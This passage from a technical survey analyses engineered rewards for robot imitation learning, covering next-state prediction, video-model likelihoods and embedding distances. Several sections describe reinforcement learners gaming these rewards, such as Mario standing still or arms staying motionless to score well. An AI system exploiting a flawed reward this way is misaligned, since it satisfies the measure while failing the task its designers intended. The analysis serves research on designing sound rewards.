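**Reachability.** A learner with a weaker motor or a shorter arm than the demonstrator may be unable to reach the demonstrated states, and its closest imitation may be useless. Suppose the demonstrator lifts a cup over a ten-centimetre wall, but the learner can lift it only eight centimetres. If the learner stays near the recorded path, it presses the cup against the wall. Carrying the cup around the end of the wall would work, but it earns a worse score because it takes the cup far from the recorded path. Some methods avoid this by letting the learner skip the parts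 of a demonstration that it can't perform (Lee and colleagues, as reported by Burnwal and colleagues).

**Ranking.** For most of training, the learner compares imperfect rollouts with one another, so the reward must rank these correctly even if a perfect copy would be good. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a substitute reward *unhackable* if raising the expected return under it can never lower the expected true return. The paper proves that this almost never holds when the learner may use any policy, including random ones. Unless the two rewards rank all policies identically, it holds only if one of them is constant.

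The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each situation. When two such sums use different weights, some change in the visits will usually raise one and lower the other. Useful unhackable pairs do exist for a limited set of policies, and training only reaches some of the possible policies, so the theorem doesn't rule out every engineered reward. But the two learners in the switch example already violate the premise, and a designer rarely knows in advance which policies training will produce.

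### In what sense the reward is an estimate

A statistical estimate has a defined target, normally gets closer to it as data accumulate, and can come with a margin of error. An engineered reward may have none of these properties. Torabi and colleagues don't require it to match the demonstrator's reward, and they don't name another target for measuring its error.

More demonstrations can make part of the formula precise. Averaging a thousand recorded paths gives a very good estimate of the demonstrator's average path, but it doesn't show what the path was for. If all thousand recordings omit the switch, the copying learner still has a distance of 0 from the average, and the designer may be more confident in a formula that is as wrong as before.

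Varied demonstrations can help when more of the same cannot. If the mark moves between recordings and the bottle always ends up on it, the mark evidently matters and the spot on the table doesn't. Cao and colleagues' result on varied environments is similar in spirit. The designer still has to notice the pattern and rewrite the reward formula, because extra recordings don't change which quantities the formula compares.

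The formula also returns a single number, without error bars, for every situation, including those far from any demonstration, where there is least reason to trust it. The learner treats a score of −4 there exactly as it treats a score of −4 on the recorded path. The score is an informed estimate that may leave out something important.

### Treating the formula as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a way to add the missing uncertainty. They treat the designer's formula as evidence about the true reward, not as its definition. Their central assumption is that designers tend to choose formulas that lead to good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the environment they had in mind. In other environments, what the formula rewards may be accidental.

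In their model, every reward is a weighted sum of features. Let w* be the true weights, w̃ the weights the designer wrote down and φ̃ the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. The probability that the designer chooses w̃ is then proportional to

exp(β w*·φ̃),

where β is a measure of how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a probability for each possible w*.

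Their running example is a robot that crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target, with a reward designed for maps that contain no lava. Two candidates for the true reward might be identical except that one has no penalty for lava and the other has a penalty of 10. Both give the designer's behaviour the same score on the training map, because it never touches lava. If the two were equally probable before, they still are. To plan cautiously, the robot samples candidate weights and scores each step by whichever gives it the lowest score, so it goes around the lava.

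In the simulated tests, lava covered 5% of the new maps, and the cautious robot entered it less often than one that took the formula literally. It also did better when two sensors whose readings had always matched during training began to differ, a simple model of reward hacking. The method still helped in a harder version where the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square of the map. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot did worse because its inference had to use a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, and those labels are not a weighted sum of the numbers.

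The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it requires working out what the robot would do under every formula the designer might have written. One approximation is to pretend that the robot has seen β demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃ and run inverse reinforcement learning on them. If the designer had based the formula on a recording, this approximation would turn it back into a set of imaginary recordings.

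Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Caution keeps the robot away from unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, which is hard in complex environments. Its model of the designer's mistakes is simple and leaves out systematic bias. The method can't be expected to work unless the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward. The follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the assumption that the designer's formula leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training.

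Their experiments used rewards written without demonstrations, but the idea applies fairly well to the bottle formula. If the mark never moved during training, "push the bottle to the mark" and "push the bottle to this spot" produce the same behaviour, so both remain plausible. If the robot later finds the mark somewhere else, it has a reason to ask. The idea is less promising for the switch example, because the copying learner fails in the environment the formula was meant for, which contradicts the central assumption. If position is the only feature, no candidate reward depends on the switch either, so the robot could become certain about its reward without ever considering that it should press the switch.

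## Rewards from predicting the demonstrator's next state

Kimura and colleagues use a network's prediction of the demonstrator's next state as the reference, rather than a recorded frame as in the bottle formula. The learner earns more reward the closer it comes to that prediction.

The network θ takes a state s_t from a demonstration, usually with some earlier states, and outputs an estimate of s_{t+1}. Training minimises the average of ‖s_{t+1} − θ(s_t)‖² over all the demonstrations and needs no actions. The network then stays fixed while the learner practises. The learner acts in state s_t, reaches s_{t+1} and receives

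r_t = −ψ(‖s_{t+1} − θ(s_t)‖),

where ψ is a function that the designer chooses to reshape the distance.

Suppose the demonstrator moves the bottle one centimetre per step towards the mark. When the learner's bottle is 25 centimetres away, the network predicts 24. If the arm moves the bottle only half a centimetre per step, the error is 0.5 centimetres at every step, because each new prediction starts from the bottle's current position. Under the bottle formula, the same slow arm was 20 centimetres behind by step 40. But the error also stays small, at one centimetre per step, if the arm never moves the bottle at all.

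The network models the demonstrator's transitions, not the effect of actions. It estimates the average of the distribution

p_D(s′ | s) = Σ_a π_D(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

which mixes the demonstrator's policy π_D with the environment's dynamics P. Jaegle and colleagues call a model of this distribution an "effect model", because a dynamics model would take the action as an input. An effect model can predict a demonstrator's pushes perfectly and contain no information about what happens when the arm pulls.

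Leaving out the action seems to help. When Kimura and colleagues gave the network the action as well as the state, a simulated arm learned poorly from the resulting reward. They don't explain why, but a network that receives the action can predict its result, so the prediction error may be small whether or not the action was good.

### Four experiments

Kimura and colleagues tested the method on four tasks and changed the formula each time. In the table, e is the prediction error.

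| Task | Demonstrations | Predicted quantity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2,000 rollouts of a trained agent | Whole next state | −10 tanh(e), minus the size of the action |
| Mover | 800 human-guided runs | Whole next state, or position only | exp(−e/2σ²), with σ = 0.005 or 0.002 |
| Flappy Bird | 10 episodes from a trained agent | The bird's next position | exp(−e/2σ²), with σ = 0.02 |
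| Super Mario Bros. | 15 videos from five players | Next frame | max(0, ζ − e), with ζ = 0.025 |

The reacher is a two-joint arm that has to bring its tip to a randomly placed target. The prediction reward nearly matched a handwritten "dense" reward, the negative distance from tip to target, and beat a "sparse" one. The "sparse" label is misleading because that reward, −100 tanh(distance), changes at every step and is nearly proportional to the distance over the arm's short range. The arm did not learn the task when the reward came from a network that reconstructed single states and ignored their order. Behavioural cloning, which had the demonstrator's actions, did relatively well.

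In the mover task, a point has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The agent learned this faster with both versions of the prediction reward than with a handwritten reward, and predicting only the position worked best. But the handwritten reward was a weak baseline. It was the distance from the obstacle minus the distance from the target, so every point directly behind the target, as seen from the obstacle, scores as well as the target.

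The handwritten reward for Flappy Bird gave 0.1 for each step alive, 1 for passing a pipe and −1 for hitting one. The agent learned faster with the prediction reward than with the handwritten one, and it also outperformed behavioural cloning, which had only ten episodes to learn from. Kimura and colleagues credit the detailed feedback on every movement. It may also have helped that the prediction reward is an exponential and therefore always positive, so each extra step of flight raises the return even if the bird flies unlike the demonstrator.

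For Mario, the network used 25,000 greyscale frames of 42 × 42 pixels. The team compared its reward with three others: the change in Mario's position, the change in the game score, and a curiosity reward for frames that another network predicted badly. Mario learned faster with the prediction reward than with the score or curiosity rewards, and reached a good policy sooner than with the position reward. Even with the position reward, Mario did not always reach the end of the stage.

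### Mario stands still

The Mario result depended on fixing the reward. The team had started with 1 − e, which gave Mario positive rewards for standing still at the start of the stage. Enemies appear only if Mario moves, so he was safe there, and an unchanging picture is easy to predict.

The team calculated a threshold ζ from the reward for standing still at the start, and changed the formula to max(0, ζ − e). With ζ = 0.025, this subtracts 0.975 from the original reward and replaces negative results with 0. The description suggests that ζ is roughly the prediction error when Mario stands still. If so, standing still had earned about 0.975 per step out of a possible 1, or 975 over a thousand steps without discounting. A run that matched every prediction exactly but hit an enemy after 500 steps would have earned 500.

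This threshold removes the reward for one idle behaviour in one place. Mario could still earn a reward by standing in front of a plainer background, if the error there were below 0.025. The floor at zero also discards information, because a slightly unusual jump and a fall into a pit can both receive a reward of 0. The designers had to see the failure before they could calculate ζ.

Kimura and colleagues admit that none of their rewards worked in every environment without changes to its definition. Across the four tasks, they varied ψ, its scale and the part of the state that the network predicts. To choose well among such versions, a designer needs a measure of which learner performs the task better, such as Mario's position in the game. Using such a measure brings in knowledge of the true task reward that the recordings don't contain.

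### Why stillness scores well

The actual and predicted next states share a starting point, so the prediction error is the difference between the movement the learner made and the movement the network predicted for the demonstrator. If the learner doesn't move, the error is the length of the predicted movement. That length is small at high frame rates, and doubling the frame rate roughly halves it. If the network's errors on real motion are larger than that length, the learner earns more reward by staying still than by copying the demonstrator exactly.

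Averaging can make this worse. If half of the demonstrators move the bottle one centimetre left at some point and half move it one centimetre right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is no movement. Against this prediction, a learner that copies either group has an error of 1, while one that leaves the bottle alone has an error of 0. Earlier states can help if they show which way the demonstrator is about to go.

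A network that outputs probabilities can assign high probability to both left and right. The reward can then be the log-probability of what the learner did. This avoids the false average of left and right but still favours predictable behaviour. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which almost never occurs. Likewise, the most probable image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background.

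The same arithmetic applies to a demonstrator who goes left 60% of the time and right 40%. A learner that always goes left earns log 0.6, or −0.51, per choice. One that copies the demonstrator's proportions earns an average of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or −0.67. Always going left may be harmless if both routes work. But the reward also encourages the learner to seek out situations in which the demonstrator's next state is easy to predict, whether or not they bring the task closer to completion.

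### Subtracting the learner's own predictability

FORM, the method of Jaegle and colleagues, corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability under the learner's own model:

r_t = log p_D(s_{t+1} | s_t) − log p_L(s_{t+1} | s_t),

where p_D is the model of the demonstrator and p_L the model of the learner. A learner that always goes left is perfectly predictable, so its second term is log 1 = 0 and its reward stays at −0.51. A learner that copies the 60:40 split earns 0 on average. No behaviour can do better when both models are accurate, because the average return is then minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's observation sequences and the demonstrator's, a measure of difference that is never negative.

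The correction also cancels the gain from standing still. The demonstrator's model may assign a high log-probability to a motionless learner's next state, but the learner's own model soon predicts stillness with near certainty, so the log-probability being subtracted is also high.

The learner's model, p_L, depends on the policy, but ordinary reinforcement learning ignores this dependence when it adjusts the policy. Jaegle and colleagues show that this introduces no bias. The omitted term is the average gradient of log p_L under p_L itself, which equals the gradient of the total probability. Because the total probability is always 1, its gradient is zero.

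They tested FORM on 13 simulated control tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations for each and measurements of the body as input. On the humanoid running task, the demonstrator scored 737 and FORM scored 691. Plain adversarial imitation scored 0.6, but regularised versions scored between 677 and 692. On the cheetah running task, the best regularised version scored 921 and FORM scored 828. The reported experiments don't include a version of FORM without the subtraction, so they don't show how much the subtraction contributed.

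FORM had a clearer advantage when the observations included irrelevant numbers, which were random patterns of zeros and ones that stayed constant within a rollout. The demonstrations contained only some of the patterns, while the learner could encounter any of them. With eight added numbers and ten demonstrated patterns, FORM maintained its performance, while the performance of the adversarial method with a regularised classifier dropped substantially. A classifier can identify the learner from an unfamiliar pattern alone. FORM scores how plausibly each observation follows from the previous one, and a constant pattern is easy to predict even if it is new.

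The demonstrator's model remains a weak point. Its likelihood on the training data poorly predicted how well the learner would do, so the team had to train a policy to judge a model. The learner's performance also depended heavily on details of the model's training. In one test on the running humanoid, the score rose from 266 to 646 when the models learned to predict up to three steps ahead instead of one.

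### Video models as rewards

FORM used body measurements, and Jaegle and colleagues expected images to be harder. In 2023, Escontrela and colleagues used images in VIPER, which compresses each frame into a grid of discrete codes and trains a transformer to predict the next frame's codes. The reward is the log-probability the transformer assigns to the frame the learner produces.

VIPER starts from the same divergence as FORM but replaces the model of the learner's observations with an exploration bonus, such as a reward for reaching states where several dynamics models disagree. The learned behaviour collapsed without this bonus. VIPER came close to the demonstrators' performance on 15 simulated control tasks and seven Atari games. On six robot-arm tasks, it beat an agent trained on the tasks' own very sparse rewards.

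Standing still was a problem again on the robot-arm tasks, where the video model gave high likelihoods to motionless sequences and the policies rarely moved. Escontrela and colleagues suspected that the arm moved very little between adjacent frames, and found it helpful to use every fourth frame instead. This increases the expected movement between frames, so standing still becomes a larger error. They also tried a network that predicted a single embedding instead of a distribution, but agents trained with it often ended up in a stationary pose with a high reward. *PAVXploreRL* (2026), which trains models that generate robot videos, also reports that a reward based on predicted embeddings "tends to favor static but high-quality predictions".

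A video model also learns to predict details unrelated to skill. In the Atari game Pong, the recorded experts never conceded a point, so every training video showed the opponent's score as zero. VIPER's agent became erratic as soon as the opponent scored. Hiding the scoreboard when training the video model generally made the policies more stable.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, found that VIPER's rewards dropped markedly on expert videos outside the training set. They instead used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to produce possible next frames from the last two frames. The reward is higher when these possible frames vary less, and they varied less after expert-like histories than after random ones. The method therefore rewards low model uncertainty directly, although Escontrela and colleagues had listed a preference for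 low-uncertainty states as a limitation of VIPER. The learner's next frame affects the score only once it becomes part of the history for the following step.

Diffusion Reward outperformed the best competing method by 38% and 35% on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks. Every method in the comparison also received a task-completion reward, which Huang and colleagues call crucial. Diffusion Reward included a novelty bonus as well, and in nine of the ten tasks this bonus had a weight of 0.95, while the video model's reward had a weight of 0.05. Giving the video model's reward too much weight hurt performance, perhaps because the learner got stuck in local optima.

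Changes in appearance can also cause a video model to fail. Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, found that VIPER worked reasonably well when the learner's body was a different colour from the demonstrator's, but its performance collapsed when the learner's body was thicker. Their method, XIPER, translates the learner's frames into the demonstrator's appearance before scoring them as VIPER does, and it outperformed VIPER on most tasks. For a real robot arm, they checked only that the rewards rose and fell with the task's own reward, and did not train a policy.

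### Scoring the direction of a movement

Some later methods use generated video as a reference instead of scoring likelihood. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both whole generated videos and single frames from them as goals. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compare one predicted movement with one actual movement, as Kimura and colleagues did, but they compare direction and length separately.

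Dream2Reward learns from videos of people and robots performing tasks successfully. A fixed network turns each frame into an embedding, and a generative model predicts the embedding half a second ahead from four earlier frames and a written instruction. Let v be the predicted change in the embedding and u the change that the learner actually produces. The raw reward is

r = m cos(u, v) − 0.3(1 − m),

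where cos(u, v) is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, and m is the shorter length divided by the longer. A perfect match earns 1. A movement in the right direction but half as long earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35, and one of the right length in the opposite direction earns −1. Standing still when the model expects movement earns about −0.3. Because m is a ratio, a faster frame rate would not by itself make stillness look better, as it does with a plain distance. Before training a policy, the team also shifts and rescales the rewards for each task, so the zero point of the raw formula doesn't carry over.

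Zhang, Zeng and colleagues scored 400 real-robot recordings, 234 of them successful. The successful recording had the higher average reward in 95% of success-failure pairs, compared with 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, two models that estimate progress on a task. However, 200 of the successes were human demonstrations, while every failure came from a robot policy. A score that perfectly separated human recordings from policy recordings, but ranked the policy recordings at random, would already reach about 93%.

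A control experiment gives better evidence for comparing movements. The team kept the trained model but scored each recording by how well the model could remove noise from it, a measure of fit. The figure fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Fit to a model of successful behaviour was therefore not enough to identify success here, even though the same model gave a useful reference movement.

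The team then trained policies in simulation to close a drawer and a microwave. Policies trained with Dream2Reward succeeded almost every time on both tasks, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither. The team also measured reward hacking, in which a learner gains a high engineered return while failing the task. Late in training on the microwave task, the gap between the rescaled reward and the true success rate was 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine.

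On four real-robot tasks, policies trained from stored data with Dream2Reward succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials, compared with 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% for behavioural cloning. If the trials are treated as independent, the lead over cloning is about four standard errors, but the lead over Robometer is only about 1.4 and could be due to chance. The comparisons did not include VIPER or Diffusion Reward.

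Direction is hard to judge when the correct movement is very small. If a demonstrator pauses to press a switch, the predicted change is close to zero, and a slight error can reverse its direction. Dream2Reward proves that small prediction errors cause only small changes in reward, but the proof excludes this case. Dream2Reward also uses the same random noise for every prediction, so it produces only one continuation for each history and instruction. If half of the demonstrators go left and half go right, it may predict one of the two paths instead of an average that matches neither. A learner that takes the other path then gets a negative reward, even though half of the demonstrators took it too.

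## Rewards from distance in a learned feature space

The bottle formula requires the bottle's position in every frame. If that position isn't available, the simplest substitute is to subtract the learner's camera image from the demonstrator's, pixel by pixel, and penalise the sum of the squared differences. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the bottle covers 100 pixels and is 0.5 brighter than the table. If the bottles in the two images don't overlap, 200 pixels differ by 0.5 and the squared distance is 50. This distance is the same whether the learner's bottle is just beside the right spot or at the far end of the table, so moving it closer doesn't increase the reward until the two bottles begin to overlap. If a lamp brightens every pixel of the learner's image by 0.1, the distance is 100 even with the bottle in the right place.

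Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Imitation from Observation*, give the same reason for avoiding pixel distance, which is that a rough match of pixels means little unless the match is almost perfect. The usual alternative is to pass both observations through an encoder φ, a network that computes embeddings, and to use

r_t = −‖φ(o_t) − φ(ô_t)‖²,

where o_t is the learner's observation and ô_t the demonstrator's. The reward then depends on which differences φ turns into large distances. The best-known ways of training φ for this purpose date from 2017, and each dealt with a different mismatch between demonstrator and learner.

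### Two arms with different joints

Gupta, Devin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Invariant Feature Spaces to Transfer Skills with Reinforcement Learning*, worked with pairs of simulated robot arms whose states can't be subtracted from each other because their joint readings differ in number or meaning. They trained two encoders, f for the demonstrating arm and g for the learning arm, to map states into a shared space. The training data came from a simpler task that both arms had already mastered, such as reaching for a point. They paired the states that the two arms visited at the same time step and minimised ‖f(s) − g(s′)‖ over the pairs.

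Both encoders can minimize that loss by outputting zero for every input, which makes the embeddings useless. Gupta and colleagues therefore added two decoders, which reconstruct each arm's state from its embedding. States can't be reconstructed from all-zero embeddings, so the reconstruction loss keeps information in them.

When the demonstrating arm then performs a new task, the learner receives a penalty of α‖f(s_t) − g(s′_t)‖ at each step in addition to the task's own reward. The paper prints this term without a minus sign but describes it as an incentive to match. In one test, a four-link arm had to reach through a narrow opening and press a button, and the task reward depended only on how far the button had moved. The arm succeeded almost every time after seven rounds of training with the penalty, but never in 75 rounds without it. The method also worked between an arm with motors at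 its joints and one driven by tendons, whose state consists of tendon lengths and speeds.

In both tests, the encoders received only the arm's own state, so the button had no effect on the distance and the task reward had to account for it. This division is sensible, but imitation from observation usually has no task reward to account for objects outside the arm. Gupta and colleagues also warn that imperfect pairs of states can make the penalty interfere with learning once the policy is good, and they suggest shrinking α over time. They call the penalty a form of reward shaping, but it isn't potential-based, so it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

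### Translating a demonstration into the learner's scene

Liu and colleagues dealt with demonstrations that differ in viewpoint, background and object positions, which they call the *context*. Their translator takes a frame from a source demonstration and the first frame of a target demonstration, and produces the image that should appear at the same moment in the target scene. One encoder, Enc₁, turns the source frame into features, and a second encoder does the same for the first target frame. A small network combines the two into translated features z, and a decoder turns z into an image.

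Training uses pairs of demonstrations aligned in time and adds up three losses:

- The translation loss is the squared difference between the translated image and the real frame from the second demonstration.
- The reconstruction loss is the squared error when the decoder rebuilds a real frame from its Enc₁ features.
- The alignment loss is the squared distance between z and the Enc₁ features of the real frame.

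The alignment loss matters because the reward compares features that the translator produces from the demonstrations with features that Enc₁ alone produces from the learner's frames. Without alignment, the two sets of features would not necessarily be comparable.

Let z̄_t be the average of the translated features at step t over all the demonstrations, and ō_t the average of the translated images. The reward is

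r_t = −‖Enc₁(o_t) − z̄_t‖² − w‖o_t − ō_t‖²,

with a small weight w. The first term tracks features and the second tracks images, which brings back the pixel distance that the encoder was supposed to replace.

Liu and colleagues added the pixel-distance term because Enc₁ trains only on frames of competent behaviour. Early in training, the learner produces frames unlike these, and the encoder tends to give them features too close to the expert's. For example, if every training video shows an upright bottle, the features of a fallen one may come out almost the same, and the failure earns a high reward. Pixel distance avoids this problem because it involves no training, but it has other faults, which are a good reason to keep w small.

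The method learned four simulated tasks (reaching, pushing, sweeping and striking a ball) using 894 to 4,500 videos per task. A reward based on features from Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, led to reasonable progress only on sweeping, and two adversarial methods never succeeded. Removing parts of the training loss or either term of the reward reduced performance on the reaching task.

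On a real robot arm, the team used 60 to 135 human videos per task. The robot learned to ladle almonds into a pan, getting 66% of them in on average. The team left out the image term, so these trials don't test the safeguard against encoder errors. The person and the robot held the same tool, and the team cropped the videos around the relevant area, so the comparison excluded differences between a human arm and a robot arm.

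### Time-contrastive networks

Sermanet and colleagues took on that difference as well. Their encoder learns from events filmed by two cameras at once, and each training example is a *triplet* of frames. The anchor is any frame, the positive is the frame from the other camera at the same moment, and the negative is a frame from another moment in the same sequence. With d_p for the distance from anchor to positive, d_n for the distance from anchor to negative, and a margin δ, the loss takes the form that *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) writes out:

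max(d_p² − d_n² + δ, 0).

Sermanet and colleagues used a margin of 0.2. If d_p² is 0.3 and d_n² is 0.4, the loss is 0.1, and training decreases d_p² and increases d_n². If d_p² stays at 0.3, the loss is zero once d_n² exceeds 0.5, and the triplet no longer affects training.

The anchor and the positive look different but show the same situation, so the encoder has to discard viewpoint, lighting and background. The anchor and the negative may look almost identical but differ in something that changed between the two moments, such as the tilt of a cup. A single-camera version took its positives from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor. This teaches the encoder much less about viewpoint, because both frames come from nearly the same position.

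With d for the distance between the embeddings of the robot's frame and the demonstrator's frame at the same step, the reward is

R = −αd² − β√(γ + d²),

where α and β are weights and γ is a small constant, not the discount factor. The slope of the first term is 2αd, so it is steep when the robot is far from the demonstration and nearly flat when it is close. The slope of the second term is βd/√(γ + d²), which stays close to β until d is very small. Take α = β = 1 and γ = 0.0001. At d = 10 the slopes are 20 and 1, so the squared term dominates and produces large corrections early in training. At d = 0.1 they are 0.2 and about 1, so the second term still rewards fine adjustments.

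In the pouring experiment, the person in the video poured liquid, but the robot had to pour beads. After each attempt, Sermanet and colleagues weighed the beads in the receiving cup, which could total at most 189 grams. The robot poured consistently well after 10 rounds of training with one human video and after 20 with another. It failed with Inception, with an encoder trained to judge whether frames were in order, and with the one-camera version, although the last two had trained on the same footage as the successful encoder. The team found it important to include clips of robot arms in that footage.

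The one-camera version failed even though it had done almost as well as the two-camera version in a separate test on videos of people pouring. For each frame, the team used the embedding to find the nearest frame in another video, then checked whether the two frames agreed on five facts about the scene. They disagreed 21.4% of the time with two cameras and 24.3% with one. A small difference in this kind of test can therefore accompany a large difference in what the robot learns.

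### Adding motion

A single frame of a cup in mid-air doesn't show whether the cup is going up or down. *Learning Actionable Representations from Visual Observations* (Dwibedi, Tompson and colleagues, 2018) therefore embeds several frames together. On the pouring videos, the paper applies the same nearest-frame test to questions about motion, such as whether the hand is reaching for the container or moving away from it. The error fell from 30.2% with one frame to 18.3% with a window of 13 frames. The error on questions about a single moment also fell, from 18.9% to 16.8%, mainly because motion helps show whether there is liquid in the cup. A longer window of 29 frames did worse on both kinds of question.

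Torabi and colleagues list this method under reward engineering and report that it improves imitation. But in the control experiments, Dwibedi and colleagues used the embedding as the policy's input, not as its reward. A simulated cheetah that learned to walk from the embedding scored 361, compared with 390 for one with access to the true state and 146 for one that learned from raw pixels. These scores show that the embedding contains most of what a policy needs, but not that distances between embeddings measure success.

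### The hand and the bottle

Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, the hand's position and 0.05 times the bottle's position. One learner copies the hand's movement perfectly but never grips the bottle, leaving it 10 units short of the target. Another puts the bottle on the target with its hand 1 unit away from the demonstrator's.

| Rollout | Hand error | Bottle error | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
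| Hand correct, bottle left behind | 0 | 10 | (0.05 × 10)² = 0.25 |
| Bottle on the mark, hand slightly off | 1 | 0 | 1² = 1 |

The failure scores better. Changing the formula doesn't help, because any reward that falls as distance grows, including the one for time-contrastive networks, ranks these two outcomes the same way. The ranking reverses only if the bottle's weight is above 0.1.

Ordinary training can produce an encoder like this. In successful demonstrations the bottle moves with the hand, so the hand's position alone is enough to distinguish one moment from another. If the hand moves 1 unit between the anchor and the negative, their squared distance is at least 1, well above a margin of 0.2. As long as the anchor and positive are close together, the loss is zero and training does not increase the bottle's weight. It does so only if the footage also shows the hand in the same place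 with the bottle somewhere else, as when someone misses or drops it.

The nearest-frame test of Sermanet and colleagues shows signs of this imbalance. With the two-camera encoder, the nearest frame gave the wrong answer 7.8% of the time on whether the hand was touching the container, and 31.5% of the time on whether the receiving cup contained liquid. Guessing would be wrong about half the time on either question. The robot still learned to pour, perhaps because moving the container as the person did usually gets the beads into the cup. Dwibedi and colleagues list the problem as a drawback of their own method, writing that the embedding can "fixate on some objects in the environment while ignoring others".

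### Larger encoders

The encoders of 2017 were small and trained on footage of one task. Researchers can now use a large encoder already trained on huge collections of images, such as DINOv2 or SigLIP, and keep it *frozen*, without further training. This improves the distances, but the imbalance remains.

The closest test comes from robot planning. A planner predicts where each of many action sequences would lead and picks the one whose predicted embedding is nearest to the goal image's embedding. The distance is a planning cost rather than a reinforcement learning reward, but a misleading distance causes the same problem in both. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) measures the rank correlation, across pairs of frames, between distance in the embedding and distance in the variables that define the task, such as an object's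 position and angle. A correlation of 1 means that both distances rank the pairs in the same order.

| Task | Frozen DINOv2 features | Encoder trained with the planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Cube | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Two-Room | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| PointMaze | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The frozen features did better on four of the five tasks, but on three tasks their correlation was only about 0.5. Yet small networks could recover most of the task variables accurately from either embedding. Hu and colleagues explain this gap with *metric leverage*, which is how much one direction in the embedding contributes to the squared distance on average. In the bottle example, if the hand and bottle vary independently and by the same amount, the bottle contributes 0.0025/1.0025 of the squared distance, or about 0.25%. Multiplying the second number by 20 still gives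 the bottle's position exactly. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that an embedding can determine the task variables perfectly while its distances have almost no correlation with distances between the task variables.

Their remedy adds a training loss that is lower when the two kinds of distance correlate. With one of the two planners they tested, it raised success rates by between 2.5 and 10.2 percentage points across the five tasks. Training the encoder to make the task variables easy to recover, without a loss on the distances, gave less consistent gains. The remedy requires the true task variables from a simulator during training, and a person must choose which ones to use. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) leaves the encoder frozen and measures distance only in the part of the embedding that matters for planning, which also improved results.

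Frozen encoders have also produced noisy rewards. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025), a simulated humanoid had to copy a movement from video. Rewards based on similarity between SigLIP or DINOv2 embeddings were so noisy that training failed however the method paired the frames. The researchers instead trained a network to predict joint positions from an image, which gave a smoother reward. They also scaled the reward by a measure of confidence in the learner's frame, which addresses unfamiliar observations more directly than a pixel term does. *SRPO* (2025) reports that progress scores from ImageBind, another general encoder, also jumped up and down without cause.

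### Distances that work only nearby

Even an encoder with sensible weights may measure only short distances well. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares embedding distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions in an arena. The correlation was 0.67 among pairs less than 20 units apart, but never exceeded 0.13 between 40 and 120 units. Beyond about 120 units, the embedding distance began to fall as the true distance grew, so an agent could earn a higher reward by moving away from its goal.

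Walls can also make these distances misleading. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) maps distances to the goal in a U-shaped maze, using DINOv2 and another pretrained encoder. The distances were often informative near the goal, but farther away, a similar-looking spot on the wrong side of a wall could appear closer to the goal than it was. According to *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), much recent work on planning starts from the finding that straight-line distance in the embedding doesn't measure progress.

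This problem affects imitation less than planning towards a single goal image. A reward that compares the learner with the demonstration step by step uses a nearby reference, and the demonstration already goes round the wall. But if the learner falls far behind, or if the reward uses only the last frame of the recording, the comparison is again over a long distance.

### Learning from failures and preferences

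If an encoder handles failures badly because it has never trained on any, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. *WorldGuide* (2026) does this for robot policies, with a training stage that pushes apart the features of successful and failing behaviour. With this stage, a randomly chosen failure was more likely to get a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. The probability rose from 0.78 to 0.87 for moments just before a failure, and from 0.74 to 0.85 for moments after one, which the score had not been fitted on. When the researchers changed only the reward used in policy training, it helped only if it distinguished failure from success.

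This evidence makes it risky to rely on demonstrations alone, as some current proposals do. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes to score an attempt by its distance from the final frames of successful demonstrations, using the frozen encoder already in the robot's policy. It keeps the final frames as separate references and compares each attempt with the nearest few, which avoids averaging different successful outcomes into one that nobody demonstrated. The reward has no published results yet. The planned tests include cases in which an image can look right although the task has failed: an object beside the container, an object still held above it, and the wrong object in it.

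People can also correct an encoder by stating preferences, which provide information missing from the recording about which differences matter. RAPL, the method in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), adjusts the features to fit a person's choices between behaviours, then computes a reward from distances between those features. With simulated people, it matched the true reward on a task about avoiding an area and beat other visual rewards on a task about grouping objects.

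### Measuring the object directly

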